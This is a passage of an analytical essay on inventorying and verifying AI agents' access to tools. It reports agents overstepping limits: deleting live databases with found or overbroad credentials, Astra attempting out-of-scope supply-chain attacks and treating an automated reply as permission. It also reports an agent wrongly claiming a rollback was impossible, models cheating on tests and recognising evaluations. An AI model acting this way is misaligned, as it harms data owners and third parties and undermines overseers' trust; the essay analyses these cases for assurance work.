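The last two columns are estimates, because they use Cihon and colleagues' consensus scores in place of the three raters' separate scores. These estimates suggest that the raters agreed about actions almost as often as about orchestration, despite the large difference in kappa. Most of that difference arises because many applications cluster at the top of the actions scale.

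The kappa of 0.30 is still a problem. If nearly everything belongs at the highest level, a rating is useful for identifying the exceptions, and a low kappa means that the raters did this unreliably. But the figure is very imprecise. With three raters and ten applications, changing one two-to-one split to a unanimous score would raise the kappa for actions by about 0.2, if chance agreement stayed the same. A pilot of this size can show that rating actions from code is difficult, but it can't measure the difficulty precisely.

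### Rating 177,436 tools from their descriptions

Stein worked on a far larger scale, with much less detailed material. He searched the code-hosting site GitHub for projects that mention an MCP server, added those in a public registry called Smithery, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 check the 73,338 candidates, which left 19,388 servers. The model then extracted each server's tools from its README, the page where a developer explains what a project does.

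The model classified each tool's direct impact as perception, reasoning or action, based on the tool's name, description and required inputs, along with a summary of the server. Stein also had it rate generality. A narrow-purpose tool works in a constrained environment, such as the interface of one payment company, while a general-purpose tool gives access to an unconstrained one, such as a web browser or all the files on a computer. The model rated generality once per server because a server's tools usually work in the same environment.

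Fourteen people with a master's degree or doctorate in machine learning checked the model's labels. Eight labelled 100 tools each and six labelled 100 servers each, all without seeing the model's answers. This is a stricter check than asking whether an answer looks acceptable. They agreed with the model on direct impact 81% of the time (kappa 0.7) and on generality 72% of the time (kappa 0.3).

In each of these pairs of numbers, the percentage shows how often the validators agreed with Claude, while Stein describes the kappa as agreement across the validators, so one can't be converted into the other.

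The 72% figure is weak evidence of agreement because only about 21% of servers in Stein's data were in the general-purpose category. If the validators' sample had the same mix, a person who answered "constrained" every time would have matched the model on about 79% of servers, more than the validators did. Direct impact is a tougher test because its categories are more even. About half of all the tools are perception tools, so always answering "perception" would have matched the model about half the time, compared with 81% for the validators.

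Stein doesn't explain why generality was harder to judge. One likely reason is that a tool that connects to only one service can still let an agent do many different things. His instructions to the model list GitHub's interface as an example of a constrained environment, but GitHub can run programs that its users upload. A validator could reasonably put a tool that starts such a program in either category.

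Good agreement also wouldn't establish that the ratings are right, because Claude and the validators all relied on developers' descriptions of their tools. If a README describes a tool as fetching a customer's record but omits that it also updates the record, every rater will wrongly call it a perception tool. Someone who read the code might catch the mistake.

Neither perception nor action captures stakes, so Stein matched each tool to a work task in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and then to an occupation. O\*NET asks workers how much their decisions affect other people and their employer's finances and reputation. By this measure, most action tools support medium-stakes occupations such as systems administration, with finance as the main exception. Because the score comes from the occupation rather than the action, a tool that processes medical images gets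 the high score of medical work, even though it can't prescribe anything.

### How far do the trends depend on the ratings?

Stein's best-known result, that action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads, depends on the more reliable of the two labels. Among tools from registered companies, the share rose more steeply, from 21% to 71%. Most of the later growth came from tools that operate a browser or a whole computer.

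The trend toward general-purpose tools has weaker support, because it depends on the label that validators found harder to apply. General-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50% of downloads, while their share of published servers hardly changed. If these figures are right, developers kept offering about the same mix of tools, and users increasingly chose the general-purpose ones.

Both trends also rely on download counts, which have several weaknesses. Stein found download figures for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers. He counts each download of a server as one use of every tool on it, so downloading a file server adds to the total for its editing tool even if the agent only reads files. The counts also leave out servers that run remotely and copies that a company has stored, so Stein cautions that they may mostly reflect what developers are trying out.

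Downloads are also concentrated in very few servers. On NPM, one of the two software registries Stein used, 13 servers accounted for 79.3% of all downloads. Stein acknowledges that misclassifying a few popular servers could affect his results. The validation can't rule this out because it used random samples, in which the most popular servers would rarely appear. Having several people rate those 13 servers from their code would take little work and would increase confidence in the trends more than validating another thousand obscure servers.

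Financial transactions are the case in which Stein's ratings come closest to directness. His work was part of a trial project with UK financial authorities, which wanted early warning of agents that make payments. For this he used a five-level scale:

- **Level 0:** the server has nothing to do with payments.
- **Level 1:** it can only show information, such as invoices or past payments.
- **Level 2:** it can create a payment request or link, but cannot make the payment.
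- **Level 3:** it can pay through another company, such as PayPal.
- **Level 4:** it can pay directly, for instance with a blockchain transfer.

Level 3 payment tools act more directly than level 2 tools, because at level 2 somebody else still has to pay. The label "action" would not distinguish the two levels, since creating a payment link and transferring cryptocurrency both change something outside the model. Six validators matched the model's payment ratings 83% of the time, with a kappa of 0.42. Agreement was better than for generality but well below that for direct impact, even though the payment scale describes each level in concrete terms.

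The number of servers that can execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. This 34-fold increase was roughly in line with the growth in public tools of all kinds, which was about 36-fold over the same period. A financial regulator would still have reason to care about the absolute number, and about Stein's finding that many of the new tools are for cryptocurrencies, where payments are harder to reverse.

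### Why the two studies' figures aren't comparable

The higher kappa for direct impact (0.7, against 0.30 for actions) does not show that short descriptions are a better basis for ratings than source code, because the raters were answering different questions. Cihon and colleagues asked whether an application can take no actions, a fixed set of actions or arbitrary ones, while Stein asked whether a tool reads, reasons or changes something. For example, a tool that fetches web pages through one chosen search engine is a bounded action on the first scale and perception on the second.

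The question about arbitrary actions is closer to Stein's question about generality, for which his kappa was also 0.3. The match suggests that people in both studies had trouble judging how much a broad tool lets an agent do, but it is weak evidence because the studies differed in so many other ways. Cihon and colleagues applied their own scale to whole applications, where the relevant code could be anywhere, while Stein's validators were outsiders who labelled single tools or servers from a short text. Most of the applications were also at one end of the scale, which lowers kappa even when raters make no more mistakes.

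Neither study had the same people rate the same agents from both code and descriptions using one scale, so the studies don't establish which source gives more consistent ratings.

### Sum, average or most severe entry?

An inventory may contain dozens of rated entries, but a company or regulator with hundreds of agents will want a single rating for each agent. Cihon and colleagues avoided combining ratings by reporting each attribute separately. Stein gave each server the rating of its most severe tool, so a server with one action tool and nine perception tools counts as an action server.

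The choice of rule can reverse the order in which agents appear. Suppose that an assessor scores every tool from 0 to 4 according to the worst effect it could plausibly have. The refund agent's tools for reading orders, reading email and writing notes get 1 each, sending email gets 2, and issuing refunds gets 3. The table compares it with three other hypothetical agents:

| Agent | Scores | Sum | Average | Most severe |
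|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Refund agent** | 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 | 8 | 1.6 | 3 |
| **Refund agent with ten extra reading tools** | The same, plus ten scores of 1 | 18 | 1.2 | 3 |
| **Payments agent** | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 15 | 3 | 3 |
| **Database agent that can delete everything** | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Adding up the scores, much as EU law adds up the hazardous substances stored at one site, ranks the agent with many reading tools highest and the database agent lowest, because many small entries can outweigh one catastrophic one. The sum also depends on how the developer divided up the software, since five separate file tools count five times but a single code-execution tool that can do the work of all five counts once. Adding also treats a score of 4 as four times as bad as a score of 1, although the assessor only meant that it is worse.

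If ratings are averaged, the refund agent's rating falls from 1.6 to 1.2 when it gets ten more reading tools, even though it can still do everything it could do before. A developer could make a dangerous agent look safe by padding its inventory with harmless entries.

Rating by the most severe entry avoids both problems and requires only that the scores be in the right order. But it gives the refund agent and the payments agent the same rating, though the payments agent has five ways to cause serious damage and the refund agent has one. One mistaken score can also determine the whole result. Ratings also cluster near the maximum as agents get more tools. In Stein's data, 36% of tools are action tools, but about 58% of servers have at least one.

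Empowerment helps explain when each rule works. Suppose one tool has two possible outcomes, another has eight, and the two are independent. Together they have 16 combinations of outcomes, or log₂ 16 = 4 bits, which is the sum of their separate values of 1 bit and 3 bits, so adding is right for independent tools. If both tools reach the same eight outcomes, as a Drive tool and a browser might reach the same files, the pair still gives 3 bits, so taking the larger figure is right. The theory doesn't support averaging, which can lower the rating when a tool is added. An extra tool never reduces an agent's empowerment, because the agent can leave it unused.

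Some pairs of tools allow an agent to do more together than separately. In the experiment by Song and colleagues, the page with the password and the login form were of little use separately, but together they gave access to the administration site. All three rules miss this because they start from scores that an assessor gave each tool individually.

When sorting many agents, a reasonable compromise is to report the most severe score and the number of entries with that score. The refund agent would then be "3, one entry", the payments agent "3, five entries" and the database agent "4, one entry". The assessor should score each tool together with the resource it reaches and any limits on it, because Cihon and colleagues describe impact as an interplay between the actions an agent can take and the environment it works in. Code execution might get a 1 in a sealed container with no network connection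 and a 4 on the shop's live server.

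## Is access easier to verify than behaviour?

A rating is only as good as the inventory behind it. Suppose an insurer considers covering the online shop against losses from its refund agent, and sends an inspector to check the five-entry inventory. The shop tells her, "This is what the agent can reach." That sentence contains four claims, and any of them could be false while the others are true:

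- **Completeness:** the agent has no access that the list leaves out.
- **Accuracy:** each entry describes its tool correctly. The tool for reading orders, for instance, doesn't also change them.
- **Currency:** nothing has changed since the date on the list.
- **Enforcement:** the limits work, so a refund of €201 would actually fail.

The inspector could check the accuracy of a single entry in an afternoon. Checking that the inventory is complete is much harder, and completeness matters most if the inventory is to serve as an upper bound.

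### Checking an entry against the code

To check an entry, the inspector can first look at the settings of the payment provider that issued the agent's key, which show what operations the key permits. The provider uses these settings to accept or reject requests, so they are better evidence than the shop's own description. She can then try the key. If it issues a one-cent refund to a test account, the agent has refund access.

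The settings don't show what a tool does with its access. The order-reading tool may use a login that can also edit orders, and only the code shows whether the tool edits them.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared tools' descriptions with their code across 2,214 servers written in Python. They counted a tool as inconsistent if its code did something other than what the description promised or had effects the description didn't disclose. One illustration is a weather tool that returns the forecast but also saves the city in the user's history and reports the query to an analytics service.

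The study's software collected the code for each tool, including up to three layers of helper functions. Without running the code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 then compared it with the tool's description. Of 17,030 tools with a description, the software flagged 1,907 (11.2%) as inconsistent, and 35% of all servers had at least one such tool. Another 2,170 tools had no description.

The most common error, found in 35.4% of the inconsistent tools, was a description that listed functions missing from the code. An inventory based on those descriptions would overstate the agent's access. Other descriptions understated access by leaving out side effects, such as changing stored data or sending it elsewhere. These made up 24.8% of the inconsistent tools, or about 470 tools, which is 2.8% of the tools with descriptions. The full share of understated tools must be higher, because some descriptions omitted entire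 functions.

An inspector who uses a language model to compare a tool's description with its code should word the question carefully. Shi and colleagues tested two wordings on 400 tools that people had checked by hand. When they asked the model whether the description and code were consistent, it found only 47% of the real inconsistencies. When they asked whether the two were inconsistent, it found all of them, but about a fifth of its reports were false alarms. The model found 97%, with 4% false alarms, when they asked both questions and had it resolve any disagreement between its answers.

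The 97% is probably too high for ordinary use, because the software had flagged half of the 400 tools in the sample. People found five inconsistent tools among the 200 it had not flagged. If the same share holds for the roughly 15,100 unflagged tools in the full dataset, the software missed almost 380 inconsistent tools and found about 83% of the real inconsistencies. The true rate of inconsistency would then be around 13% instead of 11.2%. This correction is rough because it extrapolates from only five tools.

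Correct descriptions also don't settle how to rate the tools, since raters often disagree about how much a broad tool permits.

### How a solver checks an access policy

Many agents work in cloud services, where customers control access by writing policies. A policy is a set of rules for who may do what to which resource. The rules interact, so people easily misread them.

*Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes Zelkova, a program that Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses to prove facts about access policies. Some AWS customers had been searching their policies for suspicious patterns, such as a wildcard that opens a file to everyone. These searches are unreliable because they don't fully account for how rules combine. Other customers tried to list every possible request, but there were far too many.

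Each statement in an AWS policy allows or denies certain actions by certain users on certain resources, sometimes under conditions such as the network the request comes from. AWS refuses all requests by default. A request succeeds only if at least one "allow" statement matches it and no "deny" statement does. Zelkova writes this as a logical formula:

Permitted = (allow₁ or allow₂ or …) and not (deny₁ or deny₂ or …)

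Backes and colleagues illustrate this with a university's course folder. Under policy X, students can read the exam, and teaching assistants can read both the exam and the answers. Under policy Y, everybody can read everything in the folder, except that students can't read the answers. For requests to read a file, the two formulas are:

X = (user is a student and file is the exam) or (user is an assistant and file is the exam or the answers)

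Y = (file is in the folder) and not (user is a student and file is the answers)

Zelkova can check whether X implies Y, meaning that Y permits every request that X permits. It uses an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that determines whether any values can make a formula true. The solver looks for a counterexample, a user and a file for which X is true and Y is false. If none exists, the solver can prove this from the formulas themselves without trying every user and file, so the result covers all possible requests.

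The implication doesn't hold in the other direction, because policy Y lets a stranger read the class roster and policy X doesn't. Whoever wrote Y presumably wanted to hide the answers from students and made the rest of the folder public by mistake.

An inspector can use the same comparison to check part of an inventory. If the shop keeps its orders on AWS, she can write a policy that permits only what the inventory lists, which is reading orders and writing notes on them. If the agent's real policy implies hers, it grants nothing beyond the list, and if hers also implies the real one, the two are equivalent.

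A solver can catch mistakes that a careful reader might miss. Backes and colleagues show two policies that differ by one prefix. Both seem to let only one named source send messages to a queue, but the prefix in the second changes the condition to "if the request names a source, it must be this one", so anybody can get around it by not naming a source.

No known method solves this problem quickly in every case when policies contain wildcards. Zelkova still answered 99% of a million randomly selected questions within 160 milliseconds. It returns "unknown" if the solver runs out of time or the policy contains something Zelkova can't handle, and the inspector should then treat that entry as unverified.

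### When several policies apply

A correct proof about one policy can still mislead the inspector, because AWS often applies several policies to the same request. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Ace, a role in one AWS account that requests a photo stored in another. Ace's own policy permits it to read the photo, and the storage policy grants access to Ace's whole account without naming Ace. AWS allows the request because the account can pass its access on to Ace.

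Suppose the inspector checks the two policies separately and requires both to permit the request. Zelkova would correctly report that the storage policy alone grants Ace nothing, and the inspector would then wrongly leave the photos off the inventory.

Barnett and colleagues built a model that follows access as one identity passes it to another. It agreed with the software that makes AWS's real decisions on all of the roughly 1,500 combinations of policies and requests they tested. They also wrote a program that followed AWS's public documentation, but it missed two unusual situations. AWS has since changed the documentation. An inspector who relied on the old version could have made the same mistakes.

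The tests covered how policies combine but relied on Zelkova's analysis of each individual policy without checking it. Barnett and colleagues all work at Amazon, and the decision software is closed-source, so outsiders can't fully repeat the comparison.

Amazon uses the model internally to find every identity that its policies allow to access certain sensitive data. Customers can use a related service, IAM Access Analyzer. *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* describes the method behind that service, which condenses a complex policy into a short list of who has access to a resource.

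These proofs cover only access that AWS policies control. The refund agent's payment key and mailbox token work on other companies' systems, so proving that its AWS role can only read orders and write notes would leave the refund and email entries unverified.

### Do the limits work?

The €200 refund limit is easy to check if the payment provider enforces it. The inspector can use a test account to request a €201 refund with the agent's key and see whether the provider rejects it. If the limit exists only in the agent's instructions, the inspector has to test the agent's behaviour by asking it for the refund. The agent may refuse the inspector's request and still agree to a customer's more persuasive one.

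Reading source code is often not enough to verify access. *Exposed by Design* (2026) criticises three large studies of MCP servers for examining only registry entries or code, which can't show whether a running server enforces its access controls or how its operator has configured it. A developer might publish code that checks every user's identity, while an operator runs it with that check turned off. An inspector therefore has to test the system that the operator runs.

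Approval rules need the same kind of check. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, examined 1,723 applications on GitHub that connect models to MCP tools. Users could turn tools on or off in 77.2% of them, but only 37.2% had an approval step that blocked a tool call until somebody responded. In most of the others, the model could call any enabled tool at any time. An inventory entry that mentions "human oversight" could describe either design, so the inspector should ask for a demonstration that a person can stop an action by refusing the call.

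Logs are the most widely available evidence, since 90.8% of the applications kept them. The inspector can search the refund agent's log for payments above €200 or, at a shop that requires approval, for payments without a recorded approval. One such payment would prove that the limit had failed. A log with no such payments is weaker evidence that the limit works, because the agent may never have tried to exceed it. Logs also omit any access that the agent has but hasn't used.

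Who keeps the log also matters. If the agent can edit it, or the shop can remove embarrassing entries, the inspector should compare it with the payment provider's records.

### How long does a list stay true?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the surrounding software. It recommends that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw the finding automatically when an assumption no longer holds. For the refund agent, the inspector could write that her findings apply only while the agent has the same credentials, refund limits and five tools.

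Somebody then has to notice when a policy changes. Cloud services make this fairly easy. AWS Config, which records changes to a customer's resources, can run a Zelkova check whenever someone creates a resource or changes its policy. An administrator who widened the agent's access could get a warning the same day.

Tools on outside servers are harder to track. *Exposed by Design* mentions the "rug pull", in which a server changes what a tool does after the user has agreed to use it. The inspector can save a copy of each tool's name, description and inputs and have software compare it with the current version. This would catch a changed description, but it would find nothing if the operator changed only the tool's code.

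Brundage and colleagues suggest matching how often something is checked to how quickly it changes. Auditors would examine slow-moving things like governance periodically, review a system after a major release or incident, and use software to watch for configuration changes. An inventory contains both slow-changing and fast-changing information. The name of the head of finance might stay correct for years, while the list of connected tools could change every week.

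### Why completeness is the hardest claim

Suppose the inspector finds a working administrator token in a file that the agent can read. One successful login proves that the inventory is incomplete. If she finds no such token, she has learned much less, because she may have looked in the wrong places. The agent might have access to a saved browser session, or to an old email in which an employee sent a colleague a password. To prove that the agent can reach only the order database, she has to rule out every other system.

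A search for credentials can't do this, but controlling the agent's connections can come much closer. The shop could run the agent in a sealed environment with a single exit, where software would pass on requests to the order database, the mailbox and the payment provider, and block all others. The agent then couldn't use a stray password for the accounting system, because it couldn't connect to that system. The inspector would still have to look for extra credentials to the three permitted services, such as an administrator's password for the order database.

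She would also have to verify that the environment has only one exit. *Reachability Analysis for AWS-based Networks* describes Tiros, a tool that translates the settings of an AWS network into logic and uses automated provers to check them, much as Zelkova does for access policies. Customers and auditors can use it to find violations of their network requirements.

Even organisations with a lot of technical expertise make serious mistakes about network access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests that the company ran with an outside evaluation company. Anthropic told its models that the test environments had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the environments connected, and models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Neither company knew about the misconfiguration until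 Anthropic reviewed records of 141,006 test runs in July 2026, although the earliest incident dated from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached hadn't noticed anything.

In effect, the inventory had a false entry for internet access, and both parties believed it. Anthropic acknowledges that checking all internet routes before the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Trying to open a public website from inside the environment would probably have exposed it, though a failed attempt would have ruled out only the route tested.

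Even if its permissions are set correctly at the start, a capable agent may gain more access during operation, for example by exploiting an unknown software flaw.

### What do clean test runs establish?

Behavioural tests can't prove that the agent will never refund the wrong customer, but under certain assumptions, testers can use statistics to quantify the remaining uncertainty. An inspector who has searched a few likely places and found no extra passwords can't prove that the agent has none, and has no comparable way to quantify the uncertainty.

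Suppose that the agent has the same unknown probability *p* of failing on every run, and that the runs are independent. The probability of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability is 5%, since a higher failure rate would make a clean record even less likely:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 clean runs, the upper bound is 0.3%. The shop's agent can make 500 refunds a day, so that bound is still compatible with an average of 1.5 wrong refunds a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about 3 million clean runs.

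The misconfigured evaluations show how easily a test can miss a rare event. Six of the 141,006 runs led to unauthorised access, or about one in 23,500. If Anthropic had reviewed 1,000 randomly chosen runs, it would have had a 96% chance of finding none of the six.

The six runs also show why independence matters. Four used the same test scenario, and the other two each used a different one. Repeating some other scenario thousands of times might never have produced an incident. Deployed agents also face people who look for weaknesses. A fraudster who tries many phrasings until one works will find failures much more often than random tests would.

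The shop can avoid this problem where a limit on access is enough. A limit at the payment provider is a more reliable way to rule out single refunds above €200 than 3 million test runs. But the inventory doesn't show how often the agent refunds the wrong customer within that limit, so the shop has to observe the agent's behaviour.

### Can models recognise a test?

The 3/*n* bound also depends on the agent behaving the same way in tests as in real use. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell the two apart. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 12 models by showing each model records of tests and of real use, 746 in all, and asking up to five questions about whether each record came from a test.

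The answers were scored by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test record a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen record of real use, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. Within each family of closed models, the newest model scored highest.

Some of this success may reflect the choice of records. The tests included many short questions and answers, while the real use included more long coding sessions, so a model could tell some of them apart by format alone. Li and colleagues also found that how test-like a record of real use seemed depended partly on which model wrote it, and they adjusted for part of this effect.

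These studies asked models directly whether they were being tested, so the scores measure the ability to recognise tests, not whether models think about this unprompted or behave differently as a result. The evidence on whether it changes their behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding or removing a model's reasoning about being in a test changed how often it took covert actions. It also cites a 2026 experiment on open-weight models, which are available to download, in which similar changes had at most small effects on the answers.

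*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies linking models' unprompted statements that they are being tested to more refusals and inflated safety scores. This link could have another cause, such as prompts that are both obviously artificial and obviously harmful. The paper also cites stronger evidence from an experiment in which researchers altered a model's internal representation of being tested, which changed how often it complied with harmful requests.

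Recognising a test could also make a model behave worse. After the July disclosure, Anthropic put two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, in a simulated version of one of the incidents. They took harmful actions substantially less often than the earlier model had, but still at rates that Anthropic found concerning. They took these actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, and Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the results to the real world. The models might have been more careful if they had believed that real companies were at risk.

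Access is easier to verify than behaviour in one respect. A payment key grants the same access whether or not the model recognises an inspection, so the inspector doesn't need to hide the inspection from the model. But the shop running the agent could remove an embarrassing credential before she arrives and restore it after she leaves.

### What developers disclose

An outsider without an inspector's access has to rely mostly on what developers publish. Staufer and colleagues looked for information to fill 45 fields for each of 30 leading agents. They used public material, correspondence with developers and, where possible, demonstration accounts, but ran no experiments on the agents. They found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields (17%), including 135 of the 240 fields on safety, evaluation and social impact (56%).

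Their records distinguish "none found", used when they found no public information, from "none", used when they confirmed that the agent lacked the feature. An inventory needs the same distinction. If the approval field for a tool is blank, a reader can't tell whether the agent acts without approval or the assessor doesn't know.

Developers disclosed more about what their agents can do than about how those agents are contained. Staufer and colleagues established that 20 of the 30 agents support MCP and that all five browser agents can click, type and navigate on websites. But they found documentation of a sealed-off environment for only nine agents, and of third-party testing for only three. Twelve agents either gave users no way to monitor usage or only notified them when they reached a usage limit.

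Developers had four weeks to correct the entries. Only 23% responded, and the developers of four of the 30 agents made substantive comments. Most entries therefore describe what developers have published, and the developers have not confirmed that it is complete.

Even a perfect public entry wouldn't show which tools and permissions a particular customer's agent has. For products that let businesses build their own agents, Staufer and colleagues recorded the most capable version a customer could readily set up. But one customer might connect only a calendar, while another connects its payroll system. The developer may not see how each customer uses the product, and the customer can't inspect the model, so an inspector may need evidence from both.

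Websites could provide an independent record of what agents do on them, but only if they can recognise the agents. Staufer and colleagues found that seven of the 30 agents had published stable identifiers and network addresses that a website could check. Six agents used identifiers resembling those of an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which lets a website confirm where they came from. If one of the six placed a suspicious order with the refund agent's shop, the shop's log might look the same as if a person had placed it.

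Brundage and colleagues argue that meaningful assurance requires independent auditors with access to non-public information, and propose four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them. The first level corresponds to the best current practice, and the second requires more access to internal information. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and Brundage and colleagues think the third and fourth levels aren't feasible yet. An audit at the first level could therefore find honest mistakes in an inventory, but couldn't rule out that a developer had deliberately left a credential off it.

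## Do permissions predict harm?

An insurer can use a verified inventory to work out how much the refund agent could pay out in a day, but the premium she sets depends on how much it will probably pay out by mistake.

The usual way to combine how likely a loss is with how large it is is expected harm. For every harmful action the agent could take in a given period, she multiplies the probability by the severity, then adds up the results:

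Expected harm = P(a₁) × S(a₁) + P(a₂) × S(a₂) + …

Here a₁, a₂ and so on are the possible harmful actions, P is the probability that the agent takes a given action, and S is the damage if it does. Each repetition of an action is a separate term.

An inventory puts much tighter bounds on the severity of harm than on its probability. If an agent has no access that would allow an action, and no indirect route to it through other programs, the probability of that action is zero and it adds nothing to the expected harm. A spending limit caps severity. But the probability of a permitted action could be almost anything. An approval rule lowers it, but how much depends on how carefully somebody reads the requests.

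The refund agent can issue 500 refunds of €200 a day, so the ceiling is €100,000 a day whichever model runs it. If the agent uses its whole allowance, the expected loss depends on how often it refunds someone wrongly:

| Wrongful refunds | How often one happens | Expected loss per day | Ceiling per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 in 10,000** | Once every 20 days | €10 | €100,000 |
| **1 in 1,000** | Once every 2 days | €100 | €100,000 |
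| **1 in 100** | 5 times a day | €1,000 | €100,000 |

Every row has the same inventory, but the agent in the last row costs a hundred times as much as the one in the first.

The ceiling matters more when mistakes happen together. Suppose a fraudster finds a wording that always gets a refund and uses it 500 times in one day. If the chance of such a day is 1 in 10,000, it also adds €10 a day to the expected loss. The shop would hardly notice losing €200 every 20 days, but losing €100,000 once in about 27 years might close it. An inventory is useful against the larger loss because the shop can halve the most it could lose in a day by halving a limit, without knowing how likely that day is.

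The shop's email tool has no limit, so its inventory entry doesn't show the insurer how much it would cost if the agent emailed the customer list to a stranger.

### Two deleted databases

Real incidents support the claim that access determines severity. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database while Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying it out. According to Fortune (2025), the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. A code freeze was supposed to prevent any changes to live systems, and the agent had been told not to proceed without human approval.

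The freeze evidently did not change the agent's access. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent working in development had deleted production data, which "should never be possible". The company then began automatically separating development databases from production ones. With that separation, an agent that ignored the freeze and ran the same command in development would have destroyed only test data. Replit also announced a planning mode in which users could discuss changes with the agent without risking live code.

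Lemkin got his data back with a rollback. According to the agent's output, a rollback wouldn't work, and he believed this until he tried one. Replit's documentation, quoted in The Stack, described a rollback feature that also reversed database changes. An assessor who had filled in the reversibility field by asking the agent would have wrongly recorded the data loss as irreversible.

A similar deletion in 2026 depended on a single token. Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’* relays the account of Jer Crane, whose company, PocketOS, makes software that car-rental businesses use to handle reservations and payments. A Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 encountered a credential mismatch during a routine task. It looked for another token, found one in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, which hosted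 PocketOS's data. The deletion took nine seconds and required no confirmation. It also destroyed the backups, because Railway kept them in the same volume.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He didn't know that it also authorised every other operation on Railway, including deleting production data. Writing an inventory from memory, he would have listed the token as "manage domains", if he remembered it at all, whereas an inventory based on what Railway would accept would have listed it as "delete everything, including backups". The agent's rules prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them, and the agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only a test copy. If the token had covered only domains, Railway would have refused the request and nothing would have been deleted. Crane later confirmed that the data had been recovered.

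Stein draws the same lesson from incidents in which agents deleted live databases or exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. He attributes these incidents to the agents' tools for irreversible actions. But people wrote about these agents because something went wrong, and they rarely write about an agent that has had a dangerous token for a year and never used it. Cases like these therefore can't show how often wide access leads to harm.

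### Similar access, different models

To see how much the model matters, an assessor would want to compare several models doing the same job with the same access. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) came close to this comparison.

Souly and colleagues tested whether OpenAI models would attack targets outside a test. They gave the models difficult hacking challenges in which only certain networks were allowed targets. Previous attempts had failed, and the model's machine appeared to have internet access by accident. The researchers looked in particular for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that the real target uses. The models' attempts included creating fake identities and misleading the people who maintain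 open-source projects. Other language models simulated every tool response, so no real project was at risk.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 never tried to, though it was tested in fewer scenarios.

Astra and Sol should have had the same access, because Souly and colleagues tested both on the same 100 scenarios, with the tools and network described in advance. They ran each scenario five times. A language model generated the details during each run, so the runs weren't identical, but an inventory would have shown no relevant difference between the two agents, despite a gap of more than fourfold in their results.

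The gap between Astra and Sol is probably not due to chance. Runs of the same scenario tend to resemble each other, so 500 runs provide less evidence than 500 independent observations would. But even if the five runs of each scenario were counted as one observation, the gap would be more than four standard errors.

It is much less clear how often either model would do this outside the simulation. Souly and colleagues wrote the scenarios to elicit this kind of behaviour and switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block it. They also think Astra may have taken some of its actions because it recognised that it was in a simulation. But some runs ended while the model was still stuck on an earlier step, such as creating an account, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

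Instructions made a large difference too. Souly and colleagues took the ten scenarios in which Astra had gone out of scope most often in early testing and added one line: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." With the same model and tools, runs with unsanctioned action against outside targets fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. Estimating P for a deployed agent therefore requires knowing its prompt as well as its model.

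The same ten scenarios show how an approval rule can fail. Astra asked the operator for permission to do something specific in 82% of runs. No operator was there, and Astra received an automated message to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs, Astra treated this message as permission, sometimes after identifying it as automated in its reasoning. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. An inventory that recorded "asks before acting outside its scope" would have made Astra look like the safest of the three.

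### Does a model have one error rate?

The evidence on Astra suggests that the insurer can't look up a probability for each model and multiply it by the ceiling from the inventory. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from the company's internal use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as Sol, which is the reverse of AISI's ranking.

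Both results could be right. OpenAI drew its tasks from its own employees' use of the agent, while AISI wrote hacking challenges in which the legitimate approaches had already failed. A model might be better behaved in everyday work and still go further when it gets stuck. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its new model is an improvement, but its system card warns that a lack of observed failures in its tests doesn't show that the model is reliable in other settings.

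Other AISI results also vary with the setting. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested sometimes tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tests by taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to reach its goal. Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

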